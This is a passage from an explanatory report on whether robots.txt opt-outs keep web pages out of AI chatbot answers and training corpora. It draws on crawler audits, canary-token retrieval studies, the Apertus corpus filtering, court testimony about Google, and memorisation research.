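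Even if Cloudflare was right on every point, the case has limited bearing on training. Cloudflare tested Perplexity by asking it questions about newly created websites, so Perplexity was fetching pages live to answer them. If it evaded robots.txt to do so, that is a good reason to distrust its other promises, but it doesn't show that any of the pages entered a pretraining corpus.

### Figures from companies with something to sell

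Firms that handle traffic for many websites can see far more than three test sites, but most sell a remedy for the problem they measure. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024. TollBit sells a paywall for bots, so it benefits if publishers believe robots.txt doesn't work.

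The figure covers all AI bots, including live fetchers, so it may be accurate and still be weak evidence about training crawlers. The overall violation rate can rise even if no bot changes its behaviour. If half of live fetches ignore robots.txt and no training crawls do, the overall rate rises from 5% to 10% when live fetches grow from 10% to 20% of AI bot requests.

The mix of crawler traffic can change quickly. Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* (2025) reports that GPTBot's share of traffic from AI-only crawlers rose from 5% in May 2024 to 30% a year later. Cloudflare identified the crawlers by their self-reported names, so the count may include bots using false names.

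Known Agents takes the opposite position from TollBit. In its *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard*, it says the vast majority of AI data scrapers, including outside data providers, follow robots.txt, and it accuses bot-blocking vendors of selective framing. Known Agents offers automatically updated robots.txt files, so it benefits if publishers believe robots.txt works.

Where the commercial data report a training crawler separately, they are consistent with the academic results. Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs* gives TollBit's figures for the first half of 2026, in which Bytespider reached disallowed pages on about half of the European sites that named it in robots.txt. This is a share of sites, not requests, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.028 from the university site, but it suggests that Bytespider's compliance had not improved.

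### Routes that leave no trace in the log

A company can obtain a website's text without crawling the site itself. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues examined 582,281 robots.txt files from popular sites. They found 1,583 domains that in 2024 completely banned OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, but gave full access to Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. One belonged to the academic publisher Elsevier, which also banned Google-Extended. Even if GPTBot obeyed these bans, OpenAI could still get the pages from Common Crawl unless it checked the sites' preferences again before training.

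Common Crawl publishes its archive, but other data suppliers sell theirs privately, so a site owner who sees an unfamiliar bot in the log cannot tell who buys the data it collects.

Even a complete server log can't show whether Google and Apple honour training opt-outs. Their ordinary crawlers visit a page whether or not the owner has refused training through Google-Extended or Apple's equivalent, Applebot-Extended.

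Outsiders can't see what happens to a page after a crawler fetches it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) points out that the companies that run commercial crawlers don't publish what they fetch or store.

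## Live lookups: why blocked content still appears in answers

A chatbot that recites a blocked page may have looked it up without having learned it in training. For example, when a user asks how much a bridge repair cost, the chatbot's software can find a newspaper article about the repair and add its text to the model's input along with the question. The model then answers from that text without any change to its parameters.

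The software can fetch the article live while the reader waits, reuse a copy the AI company saved earlier, or take the text from a search engine's index. Only a live fetch leaves a request in the newspaper's server log at the time of the question.

### Different facts for every visitor

Seiden, Kim and colleagues traced these routes in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*. They bought 20 domains and gave each one a website about an invented person or company, such as a surrealist painter or a brand of energy drink. Every site had ten blanks, for details like a home town or the title of a painting, and the server filled them with different random values for each visitor. Requests with the same user agent and network counted as one visitor and always got the same values. If Google's crawler received one home town for the painter and Brave's crawler received another, the town in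 a chatbot's answer showed which crawler had supplied the page.

The researchers submitted the sites to Google, Bing and Brave, waited two months, and in March and April 2026 asked 22 chatbots about each site, telling them to search the internet. A single detail could match by coincidence, with odds of about one in a thousand, so the researchers ignored any crawler they could link to a chatbot by only one detail. Four chatbots, including DeepSeek, never found the sites. The other 18 probably did not learn what they repeated in training, because the people and companies did not exist and the websites were only a few months old.

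Ten of the 18 chatbots returned text that search-engine crawlers had gathered. This is unsurprising for Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, whose makers run Google and Bing. Others relied on another company's search engine. Claude and Mistral's chatbot returned the version served to Brave, while Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen returned the version served to Google, which neither Perplexity nor Alibaba had publicly documented. The requests made under Google's name came from Google's own network, so they did not come from impostors.

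An owner can therefore ban every AI crawler by name and still have the site's content appear in AI answers through a search engine. To prevent this, the site may have to leave the search engine's index altogether, and few businesses can do without the search traffic.

### Withdrawing pages after indexing

Seiden and colleagues then took ten of the sites offline and gave the other ten a robots.txt file that banned all bots. They repeated their questions after one week and after two, then restored the sites and asked again. Twelve of the 18 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, still returned content under both conditions. The researchers found that only Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, stopped under both. It returned the content again within a week after they restored the sites, which suggests that it checks a site's current state before using its text.

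The study's counts also show how much content still appeared in answers. For each site, the table gives the number of planted details that all the chatbots together repeated, excluding matches the researchers discarded as ambiguous.

| When the researchers asked | Sites taken offline | Sites that banned all bots |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change (average of all 20 sites) | 70 | 70 |
| After one week | 46 | 74 |
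| After two weeks | 28 | 65 |
| One week after restoration | 62 | 79 |
| Two weeks after restoration | 71 | 79 |

Taking a site offline cut the number by more than half within two weeks. The robots.txt ban made almost no difference.

However, the bans came after the search engines had indexed the pages. A Disallow line tells a crawler not to fetch a page again, but not to delete an existing copy. A site that had banned all bots from its first day might never have entered an index, but the researchers did not test that. Two weeks may also be too short for a ban to take effect on a little-known site, which crawlers seldom revisit. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI's documentation says its search systems can take about 24 hours to adjust to a changed robots.txt. Yet two weeks after the ban, ChatGPT was still returning text collected by OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's search crawler.

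Three chatbots showed a more suspicious pattern. IBM's Granite, Meta's Llama and Amazon's Nova returned content from the banned sites but nothing from the offline ones, which would be expected if they opened pages live and ignored robots.txt. The planted details can't confirm this because returning visitors received the same values as before, whether a chatbot used an old copy or made a new visit. The two groups also contained different sites, which could explain the difference. Seiden and colleagues do not conclude that any crawler broke the ban.

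### Fetchers that skip robots.txt

It is easier to establish whether live fetchers read robots.txt at all, because server logs record requests for the file. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) ran two websites between September and November 2026 and asked AI services about individual pages on them. Each page contained unguessable codes, and each address included a tag that identified the service, so the researchers could match a visit to a question even when a service disguised its fetcher.

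They tested Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, the maker of Grok, through the interfaces that these companies sell to software developers:

| Company | Name the fetcher gave | Typical requests per question | Read robots.txt first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude-User | 1 | Yes, before 99.9% of page requests |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | 1 | No |
| xAI | An ordinary Mac browser | 6 | No request that the researchers could attribute to it |

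The entry for xAI is less certain than the one for OpenAI because the researchers could tag the URL of a test page but not the URL of robots.txt. They therefore could not have recognised a request for robots.txt from a visitor posing as a browser. xAI's requests came from 7,774 IP addresses, most of which did not appear to belong to data centres. A site owner would struggle to block such a fetcher by name or by IP address.

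Both test sites allowed all crawlers on every page, so the study could not test whether a fetcher would obey a ban. It shows that OpenAI's fetcher did not read robots.txt and that Claude-User had the rules. Still, a fetcher that never requests robots.txt can obey it only if another part of the company's software passes on the rules.

OpenAI's practice seems to have changed. In work first published in 2024, Liu and colleagues prompted ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to open pages on the team's test sites. Both assistants requested robots.txt first and did not open the pages if it banned them. *Do Generative AI Assistants Respect robots.txt?* (2026), by Lopez-Fonseca, Rodriguez and colleagues, examines the same question and is one of the few other studies of live retrieval that Seiden and colleagues cite.

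### Copies shared between users

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a page fetched for one customer could be used to answer another customer's question. The first customer asked for a code on a new page, which made the service fetch the page. A second customer then asked for a different code on the same page. If the second answer was correct and the server had received no new request, the service must have kept the page itself, because the first answer did not contain the second code.

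OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused the page this way in every completed trial. Google's Gemini fetched the page again each time, but the researchers could run only a limited check on Gemini, from the same account. Three consumer apps (ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant) shared pages between separate logins, and three others (DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI) did not.

OpenAI fetched a page again after about 30 minutes, whereas Anthropic and xAI could answer from an outdated stored copy for a day or more. The researchers also tested 90 popular homepages that change often. Anthropic's copy was over an hour old in 65% of its answers and over a week old in 7%.

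Websites can send an instruction called Cache-Control with each page, which limits how long software may reuse a saved copy of the page. OpenAI and xAI ignored every version of the instruction in the test. In mid-October, Anthropic began fetching fresh copies of test-site pages marked "no-store", but it still answered from old copies of some public pages with the same mark.

Anthropic's fetcher rereads robots.txt about once an hour, so it should see a new ban quickly, but the page may already be stored by then. Chen and colleagues did not test whether a new ban makes a company discard its stored copy.

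These stored copies can make a live lookup look like evidence of training. Suppose the newspaper's owner asks ChatGPT about the bridge, gets the right price, and finds no visit from OpenAI in that day's log. This doesn't show that the model learned the article in training. Another user may have asked about the bridge twenty minutes earlier, just before midnight, which would put the visit in the previous day's log, or a search engine may have supplied the text.

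### TollBit's 15% figure

The test sites show how fetchers behave under controlled conditions. The most cited numbers on their behaviour on commercial websites come from TollBit's *State of the Bots* report for the first half of 2026, titled *The Bad Bots*. TollBit sells bot operators access to websites, so it benefits from evidence that robots.txt fails.

According to PPC Land, TollBit found that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that the sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User did so on nearly half of the European sites that named it in robots.txt. TollBit counts any request for a disallowed address as a bypass, even if the operator never agreed to follow robots.txt for user requests. That is a reasonable way to measure what publishers experience, but it doesn't show which companies broke a promise.

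A fetcher's bypass count also depends on how many sites ban it, since a bypass can only happen where there is a ban. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% of North American sites. A low count may just mean that few site owners have heard of the fetcher.

TollBit's figures from different periods do not form a trend. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* says that in the previous report, bots ignored robots.txt about 30% of the time on average and ChatGPT-User up to 42% of the time. The European 15% covers only page fetchers in one region, so it does not show that violations halved. Digiday reports that compliance was worse in Europe, where bots ignored the median site's instructions nearly three times as often as in North America.

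The categories are also imprecise, because the page fetchers include Bytespider, which Liu and colleagues classify as a training crawler. The 15% is best read as a sign that disallowed pages often reach AI assistants.

### Is a fetch for a user a crawl?

OpenAI states in its documentation that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person initiates its visits. Perplexity takes the same position, and Google states that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Their argument is that a person can open a public page in Chrome without Chrome consulting robots.txt, so software that opens the page at that person's request should be free to do the same. The standard leaves room for this view because it sets rules for crawlers and, as Chen and colleagues note, doesn't mention user-triggered fetches.

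Publishers reply that an assistant, unlike a browser, usually doesn't bring them a reader. The assistant passes the page to a model, and the person sees a summary without the site's advertisements. Research on Google's AI summaries, cited in *terms.txt*, gives an idea of the loss. Users clicked an ordinary search result in 15% of visits without a summary and 8% of visits with one, and they clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits with one. Digiday reports that TollBit's ratio of AI page requests to visitors sent back rose from 150 to 1 in the first quarter of 2026 to 227 to 1 in the second.

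Cloudflare makes the related argument that an advert on a page signals that the owner wanted a human to see it. Since 15 September 2026, its default for new domains joining its network has been to block training crawlers and live fetchers on pages with adverts, but still allow search crawlers.

The browser comparison works reasonably well when one person requests a page and nobody else sees it. It is much weaker when the company stores the page and uses it to answer other users' questions, as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do. Such a service has a good deal in common with a search engine, and robots.txt was written for search engines. Anthropic's policy also shows that a company can offer live lookups and still promise to respect robots.txt.

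OpenAI currently promises to honour a ban on OAI-SearchBot, which removes the site from ChatGPT's search answers apart from bare links, but it makes no such promise for ChatGPT-User. As Search Engine Journal points out, a site that bans both gives up its visibility even though OpenAI may not apply the ban on ChatGPT-User. Publishers may still have a reason to write that ban. FT Strategies' *robots.txt as strategic intent analysis of large publishers practices and policies* argues that a dated, public refusal could serve as evidence for regulators and strengthen a publisher's position in licensing talks.

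Looked-up text could still reach a later model if a company trains on user conversations that include it. Seiden and colleagues turned off training on their chats wherever they could. How much web text enters training this way is unknown.

### How to separate the two routes

The simplest check is to switch search off and ask again. This is easiest through a developer interface, where the tester chooses the model's tools. Some consumer apps have a switch for web search, but others search automatically. The tester should also start a new conversation and disable any memory of earlier ones, because the page's text may still be in the model's input from a previous question.

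A server log adds information if the tester controls the site:

| Search | Request in the log during the question | Answer | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Yes | Correct | Probably a live fetch, though the model may also have known the answer |
| On | No | Correct | A stored copy, a search index, a disguised visit or training |
| Off | No | Correct | Training, or a guess |
| Off | No | Wrong | The model never learned the fact, or learned it and failed to recall it |

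When search is on, new, unguessable codes like those Chen and colleagues used remove most of the ambiguity about where an answer came from. If the tester creates a code after the company finishes training the model, the model can't have learned it, so a correct answer must come from a lookup. The log then helps distinguish a fresh fetch from a stored copy.

A test can show that a model learned something in training only if the text was online well before training ended and the tester asks with search off. Seiden and colleagues suggest that their method could work over such a period. A site could show GPTBot one version of the painter's life and search crawlers another, and a later model's answer would indicate which crawler supplied its training text. The model would have to remember a detail it may have seen only once, which is also the main difficulty with markers meant to be detected in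 trained models.

The tester has less control with existing articles. If a model with search turned off gives a detail too specific to guess, it learned the detail from some document, but not necessarily from the blocked page.

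## Audits of training corpora: older crawls, republished text and other copies

If a model has learned the content of a blocked page, it may have done so from an older copy of the page or from a copy on another site. Public training corpora contain both, and the copies on other sites remain even after researchers remove the sites that opted out. In one audit, removing those sites cut the share of documents containing a passage found on nytimes.com by only a quarter.

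### Pages collected before the opt-out

Common Crawl's crawler obeys the robots.txt file in place on the day it visits. If a newspaper published an article in 2019 and banned the crawler in August 2023, the archive may hold several copies of the article from the years in between. The ban stops new visits but doesn't delete those copies. A developer who builds a corpus from the whole archive in 2026 can therefore train on the article, even though the crawler followed robots.txt on every visit.

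Most of Common Crawl's history predates the opt-outs. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, note that its data go back as far as 2008. They also checked old robots.txt files for the sites that lose the most pages when a developer respects opt-outs. They found the first ban on ByteDance's crawler in 2021 and bans on OpenAI's crawler starting in mid-2023.

### Applying today's rules to old pages

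A developer can deal with this by filtering retroactively, which means checking each site's current robots.txt and deleting the site's old pages if it now refuses AI crawlers. The developers of Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, did this for all their web data. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe the procedure:

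1. They ranked websites by how much text each had contributed to FineWeb, which is in English, and to its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. They took the top million English sites and the top million others.

2. In January 2025 they downloaded robots.txt from every site on the lists that still responded.

3. They looked for bans on any of eleven AI crawlers and control names, including GPTBot, CCBot and Google-Extended, and for bans on all crawlers.

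4. They deleted the blocked content from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.

| Corpus | Tokens before | Tokens after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (English) | 4.9 trillion | 4.5 trillion | About 8% |
| FineWeb-2 (multilingual) | 47 trillion | 45 trillion | About 4% |

Most of the multilingual loss was in widely used European languages. Fan and colleagues, who also worked on Apertus, used the same list of crawlers and reported the same 8% for FineWeb-Edu, so their figure isn't independent confirmation. The 8% is well below the 20% that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in their sample of FineWeb-Edu, but they looked only at popular sites and used robots.txt files from August 2025.

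Famous publishers account for little of the lost text. Fan and colleagues selected 25 of the 50 sites that lost the most documents, covering news, medicine, and mathematics and science, and including the BBC, WebMD and Stack Exchange. These 25 held about 12 billion tokens, roughly 3% of what the filter removed. The ten news sites held only about one billion, or 0.02% of the whole corpus. FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational pages, so news would probably make up more of an ordinary web corpus.

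Like Longpre and colleagues' count, the filter treats a ban on any one company's crawler as a refusal, so it excluded a site from a Swiss model's training data even if the site had banned only ByteDance's crawler.

The filter is lenient in other ways. The Apertus developers kept a site's pages if they couldn't get its robots.txt. A newspaper that banned AI crawlers in 2023 and closed in 2024 had no file left to check in January 2025, so its old pages stayed in. The filter also did not cover sites too small for the two lists, and it could not account for later refusals, such as those Shoptet added to its customers' shops in 2026. It would also have missed owners who expressed a refusal only through TDMRep, because the developers were looking for crawler bans.

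A current robots.txt file may not reflect the wishes of whoever wrote a site's older pages, because domain names change hands. Applying the new owner's file to the previous owner's pages could remove text whose author had no objection or keep text whose author did object.

### Google's discarded tokens

Apertus is unusual because its data preparation is public. Outsiders have little evidence about how the largest companies prepare their data, and in Google's case server logs don't help. The best evidence that Google discards opted-out pages comes from Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, who testified at an antitrust trial in Washington on 2 May 2025.

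Bloomberg's account of the hearing, published in Deccan Herald as *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*, reports that a government lawyer produced an internal Google document dated 26 August 2024. The document stated that Google had started with 160 billion tokens and removed 80 billion because publishers had opted out. Judge Amit Mehta asked whether opt-outs had therefore removed 50% of the tokens, and Collins confirmed that they had.

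The 50% is about six times the proportion that the Apertus developers removed from FineWeb-Edu, but it can't be the share of the whole web that refuses Google. The 160 billion tokens are only about 3% the size of FineWeb-Edu, and the news report doesn't explain how Google chose them. The 50% is also about five times the share of text covered by bans on Google in Longpre and colleagues' count for the largest sites in C4, so the 160 billion tokens probably came from a selection with an unusually large amount of professional publishing. The figure is good evidence that Google applied the opt-out to at least one large body of text, but weak evidence of how much text opt-outs remove in general.

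Collins also testified that the opt-out covered only work by Google DeepMind. Google's search division could take a Gemini model and train it further on pages whose publishers had opted out, as long as the result was for use in search. This included AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results. PPC Land's *Google emphasizes AI competition after court rejects Chrome breakup demands* likewise reports that the opt-out applied to training the foundation model but not to fine-tuning it for search (further training on a smaller set of data).

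In September 2025, Judge Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia declined to make Google give publishers more choice over the use of their content (*United States of America et al. v. Google LLC*, 2025). He held that such a remedy was unconnected to Google's illegal conduct.

The *Publisher Conduct Requirement*, a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on 3 June 2026, requires Google to let publishers withhold content that it collects for search from both training and grounding, inside and outside its search products. The original proposal did not cover fine-tuning for search, but the CMA added it after publishers warned that Google could use fine-tuning to get round an opt-out. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reports that Google told the CMA it expected to expand Google-Extended instead of building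 a separate training control. Collins's testimony therefore describes Google's practice in 2025, which should change at least for publishers covered by the UK rules.

### Passages that survive the filter

Even a developer who applies every opt-out to every product removes only the pages at the opted-out addresses. To see how much of the same text remained elsewhere, Fan and colleagues took pages from three sites that restrict AI crawlers and searched FineWeb-Edu for documents that shared a 50-gram with them, which is an unbroken sequence of 50 words or word fragments (the paper doesn't specify which). They searched both the full corpus and the compliant corpus, from which they had removed the opted-out sites.

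| Site | Matching documents in the full corpus | Matching documents in the compliant corpus | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% | 25% |
| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% | 9% |
| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% | 35% |

The last column divides the drop by the starting share. For nytimes.com, that is (0.354 − 0.267) ÷ 0.354, or about 0.25. The number of matching documents fell somewhat more than their share, because the compliant corpus is smaller. If it has 8% fewer documents as well as 8% fewer tokens, the number fell by about 31%, 17% and 41%.

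The audit counted documents that match the *New York Times*, and one popular article can produce many of them, so the result does not show that three quarters of the newspaper survived. Suppose 100 documents match only because they repeat the same article, and the filter removes 25. The remaining 75 all contain that article, while thousands of other articles may have disappeared from the corpus completely. Finding out how many disappeared would require checking each of the newspaper's articles for surviving copies.

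The newspaper's own pages probably made up only a small part of the 0.354% even before the filter ran, because the ten news sites mentioned above, which include nytimes.com, together supplied about 0.02% of the corpus's tokens. If most of the matching documents were on other sites, much of the 25% fall came from removing the pages of other publishers that carried the same passages and had also opted out.

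### What a match proves

Two people are very unlikely to write the same 50 words in a row by chance, so a match is good evidence that two documents share some text. It doesn't identify the author or show that either site copied from the other. One of the matches with Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, is a stanza of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" that a user had quoted in an answer and that also appears on Wikiquote. Stack Exchange has no claim to the poem, and its opt-out would not stop a language model from learning it from other sites.

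Fan and colleagues read some of the surviving matches and found that many of the nytimes.com matches were republished articles. Medical Xpress, a health news site, had republished the matching text from other sources. The Stack Exchange matches were mostly passages its users had quoted from elsewhere. The researchers don't give counts for each category, so these are impressions from a manual check.

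Republished and quoted text predictably dominates because the filter had already deleted the pages at the three sites' own addresses. Any remaining text had to be at another address, so either somebody had copied it from one of the sites or it came from a source that the site had also copied.

The audit also misses some text a model could learn from. A blog that retells an article in its own words contains the same facts but no matching 50-gram, and a page that quotes a single short sentence has no match either. The matches are therefore a poor measure of how much of the reporting remains in the corpus, though they may be a reasonable measure of copied wording.

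### Syndication, reposting and quotation

Authors want some of their text to be copied. News agencies syndicate stories, selling the same one to many outlets, and universities send out press releases for anyone to print. Fan and colleagues found an early Associated Press report on the Wuhan pneumonia outbreak on both Medical Xpress and the news site hamodia.com. They also found a Stanford press release about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome on Medical Xpress and the Australian site healthed.com.au. Each outlet writes its own robots.txt, so even if the Associated Press opted out on its own website, its story could still enter a corpus through a customer that hadn't opted out.

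This may explain why Medical Xpress had the smallest fall of the three sites. If a site mainly reprints other organisations' text, removing the site removes only one of several copies, and the organisation that wrote the text may be happy for it to circulate. Three sites are too few to confirm the pattern.

People also copy articles without the publisher's involvement. One personal site in the compliant corpus had reposted a *Times* article about a quantum computing laboratory that Google was setting up. Fan and colleagues point out that such blogs don't block crawlers, so opted-out articles can easily re-enter the corpus through them. Filtering slightly reduced the share of news articles in FineWeb-Edu and slightly increased the share of personal blogs.

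Quotations usually reproduce only part of a text. For example, the entertainment site unilad.co.uk had quoted a passage from a billionaire's *Times* article about protecting wild places. A model trained on that page could learn the quoted passage word for word without learning the rest of the article. However, people tend to quote the most striking passages, which may well be the ones a publisher later tests a model on.

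A developer could remove reposts and quotations through content-based exclusion, which means searching the corpus for the publisher's text and deleting it wherever it appears. But a simple search would also delete Stanford's press release from sites that were allowed to print it, and "The Raven" from Wikiquote. Fan and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to tell whether an individual document is compliant, and that following each site's robots.txt remains the most practical approach.

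### Mirrors and web archives

A mirror is a complete copy of a website at another address. It may have its own robots.txt file or none, and a filter that works by domain name treats it as an unrelated site. Fan and colleagues' audit would count a mirrored article as a match, but it doesn't separate mirrors from single reposts, so it gives no figure for mirrors alone.

Web archives raise a similar problem. The Internet Archive saves copies of public pages and serves them from its own address, where the original site's current rules don't apply. Software can retrieve these copies in bulk. Fan and colleagues used this method to collect monthly versions of robots.txt files going back to 2016, and it worked for all of the 20 most affected sites except theguardian.com. A developer could obtain old pages the same way, but this isn't evidence that any developer has trained on them.

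Training corpora also keep old copies of web pages, so anyone who downloaded FineWeb-Edu before a site opted out still has that site's pages. The Apertus developers published the tools for filtering these pages out, but each later user has to decide to run the filter and rerun it to catch new opt-outs.

### Copies that deduplication misses

Developers remove duplicates before training, which ought to limit the number of surviving copies. The simplest method computes a short fingerprint of each document and deletes documents with the same fingerprint. It fails if a blog adds one line above an article, because that changes the fingerprint. More tolerant methods delete documents that overlap by more than a set proportion, but they usually keep a long page that quotes three paragraphs of someone else's article.

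A fault in a safeguard led Hernández-Cano and colleagues to discover that slightly different copies of texts remained in the Apertus corpus. To prevent the models from memorising passages, the training software skipped about one token in fifty when it adjusted the parameters. It decided whether to skip each token based on the 50 tokens before it, so that identical copies of a text would always have the same gaps. Copies with different line breaks had different gaps, so a model could learn from one copy what the software had skipped in another.

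The researchers tested 10,672 passages from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books. The output closely followed the original wording in 22 cases, all from classics such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and Keats's poems, which appear in the corpus many times in slightly different forms. A newspaper article has far fewer copies than the Bible, so this won't happen to most journalism, but it could happen to a famous speech or a widely reposted essay.

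### Datasets that don't come from a crawl

Robots.txt has no effect on text that a developer buys. If the publisher sells the articles, the model learns from them with the publisher's consent. Resold copies are a bigger problem, because the publisher may not know where they went. Apertus's developers used only openly available sources, so their work provides no evidence about purchased data.

The document shown to Collins also listed YouTube videos and records of how people use Google Search as sources that could improve Google's models. If someone reads a newspaper article aloud in a video, the article's contents could enter a training corpus regardless of the newspaper's robots.txt. The news report doesn't establish that Google used either source for Gemini.

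Models may also learn opted-out content from pirated collections. Hernández-Cano and colleagues repeat the allegation that many models with downloadable parameters were trained on large amounts of illegally obtained material. They don't test it, and most developers of such models reveal too little about their data for outsiders to test it.

Text written by other models could reintroduce opted-out reporting in new words. Apertus's last pretraining stage, for example, included a multilingual set of synthetic instructions and answers. Such text has no original web page, so it can't be checked against a robots.txt file. If the model that wrote it had learned facts from a newspaper's reporting, the next model could learn some of them too. The audits don't measure how often this happens.

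It would not be hard to republish an article's facts in new words. To test their own models, Fan and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write 1,000 factual questions with answers from *New York Times* articles. They kept the questions private for copyright reasons. If they had posted them online, a crawler could have collected facts from the articles without collecting any of the newspaper's sentences.

### An illustration with ten copies

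The effect of all these routes depends on how many copies of a text exist and where they are. Call each copy in the training corpus an exposure, and assume that the model reads every copy once. Then:

```
share of exposures left = copies on sites without an opt-out
                          ÷ all copies before the opt-out
```

If an article has nine copies on other sites, an opt-out by its publisher removes only one of ten exposures, or 10%, even if every developer complies fully and also removes the original from old crawls. The same opt-out would remove every exposure to an article with no copies.

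The reduction also depends on whether the other sites opt out. If five of the nine copies are on sites that do, the combined opt-outs remove 60% of the exposures and leave four.

Deduplication can change the result in either direction, depending on when the developer does it. Suppose it works perfectly and keeps one of the ten copies at random. If the developer filters out opted-out sites first, one of the other nine copies always remains after deduplication. If the developer removes duplicates first, the surviving copy has a one in ten chance of being the publisher's own, in which case the filter deletes the only copy left. Developers who apply opt-outs to a finished corpus, as Fan and colleagues did, use the second order.

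By this arithmetic, an opt-out is most effective for text that nobody else has copied, such as a regional newspaper's report on a bridge repair, and least effective for widely copied text, such as a wire story or a viral essay. Whether a model can still learn the text from one or nine remaining copies depends on how many times it has to see a text to learn it.

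## Repetition experiments: how many copies a model needs to learn something

Language models seldom learn a passage or a fact from a handful of mentions. With more mentions, learning tends to grow with the logarithm of their number, so going from 10 to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. An opt-out that removes half the copies of a text may therefore have little effect on what a model learns, while one that removes nearly all of them can have a large effect.

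### Reciting a passage word for word

The classic curve of memorization against number of copies comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. Its training corpus was public, so they could count how often each passage occurred in it. They grouped passages by number of copies, from 2 to about 900, gave the models the beginning of each passage and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

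The models only occasionally recited a passage that had just a few copies. The success rate rose steadily with the logarithm of the copy count, and a model ten times larger recited 19 percentage points more of the passages. GPT-2, an older family trained on different text, completed only about 6% of the same passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so better guessing doesn't explain these results. Both figures come from a sample that deliberately included many heavily copied passages, so they don't give the rate for ordinary web pages.

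Copy counts from the real web can mislead, because the text people copy often may also be easier to memorise. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by choosing at random how often each text appeared. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions up to 256 times into corpora of 100 or 500 billion tokens, then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The larger model memorised text after fewer copies, and the same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus.

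Memorisation also depended on when the model saw the texts. When Wei and colleagues inserted them only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. When they inserted them only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the texts were spread throughout. If a developer saves professional journalism for the end of training, removing those copies should reduce memorisation more than removing the same number from the beginning.

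Commercial models can also recite very widely copied text, as heise online's *Autocomplete* reports of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*.

### Answering a question about a fact

Factual knowledge also grows with repetition. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. For the question of where Dante was born, for instance, the relevant documents were those that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents to more than 55% on questions with about 10,000.

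That is roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase, which gives a rule of thumb for partial removal:

```
change in accuracy ≈ 10 points × log10(documents left ÷ documents before)
```

Removing half the documents lowers the score by about 3 points, and removing 90% lowers it by 10. Removing a quarter, the reduction Fan and colleagues measured for passages found on nytimes.com, would lower it by a little over 1 point. The rule describes only an average for one old model, and it doesn't apply when no documents are left.

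The document counts are too high, because a page can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 documents by hand, and only a third contained enough information to answer the question. If the overcount is similar for rare and common facts, the rule still holds, since it depends only on the ratio between counts. People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so questions about rare facts weren't simply harder.

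Kandpal and colleagues tested whether the documents caused the accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents and hardly at all on those that had few. The second model trained on about 30% less text, which may account for a little of the drop.

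This result is compatible with the idea that removal matters most for rare facts. The first model mostly didn't know the rare facts, so removing documents about them could make little difference. The experiment also removed every relevant document from every site, which no single publisher's opt-out could do for a common fact.

### One wording or several

Repeating a sentence doesn't guarantee that a model can use the fact in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with six details such as a birth date and an employer, and trained small models on their biographies. They then trained each model to answer questions about half the people and tested it on the other half.

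Models trained on one biography per person could continue the biographies almost perfectly, but a model with 124 million parameters answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly, even though it had seen each biography hundreds of times. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with five biographies per person, which used different words and put the sentences in a different order. Making the model larger, up to 682 million parameters, didn't solve the problem when there was only one biography per person.

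The researchers traced this to how the models stored the details. After training on one fixed biography, a model could predict the employer only after reading the sentences that always came before it. With varied biographies, a model could predict all six details from the person's name alone.

Models in use probably need less variety in wording than this. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions and answers into pretraining, accuracy reached 86.6% even with one biography per person. Rewording some people's biographies also improved answers about people whose biographies had only one wording. Real corpora contain plenty of question-and-answer pages and reworded biographies.

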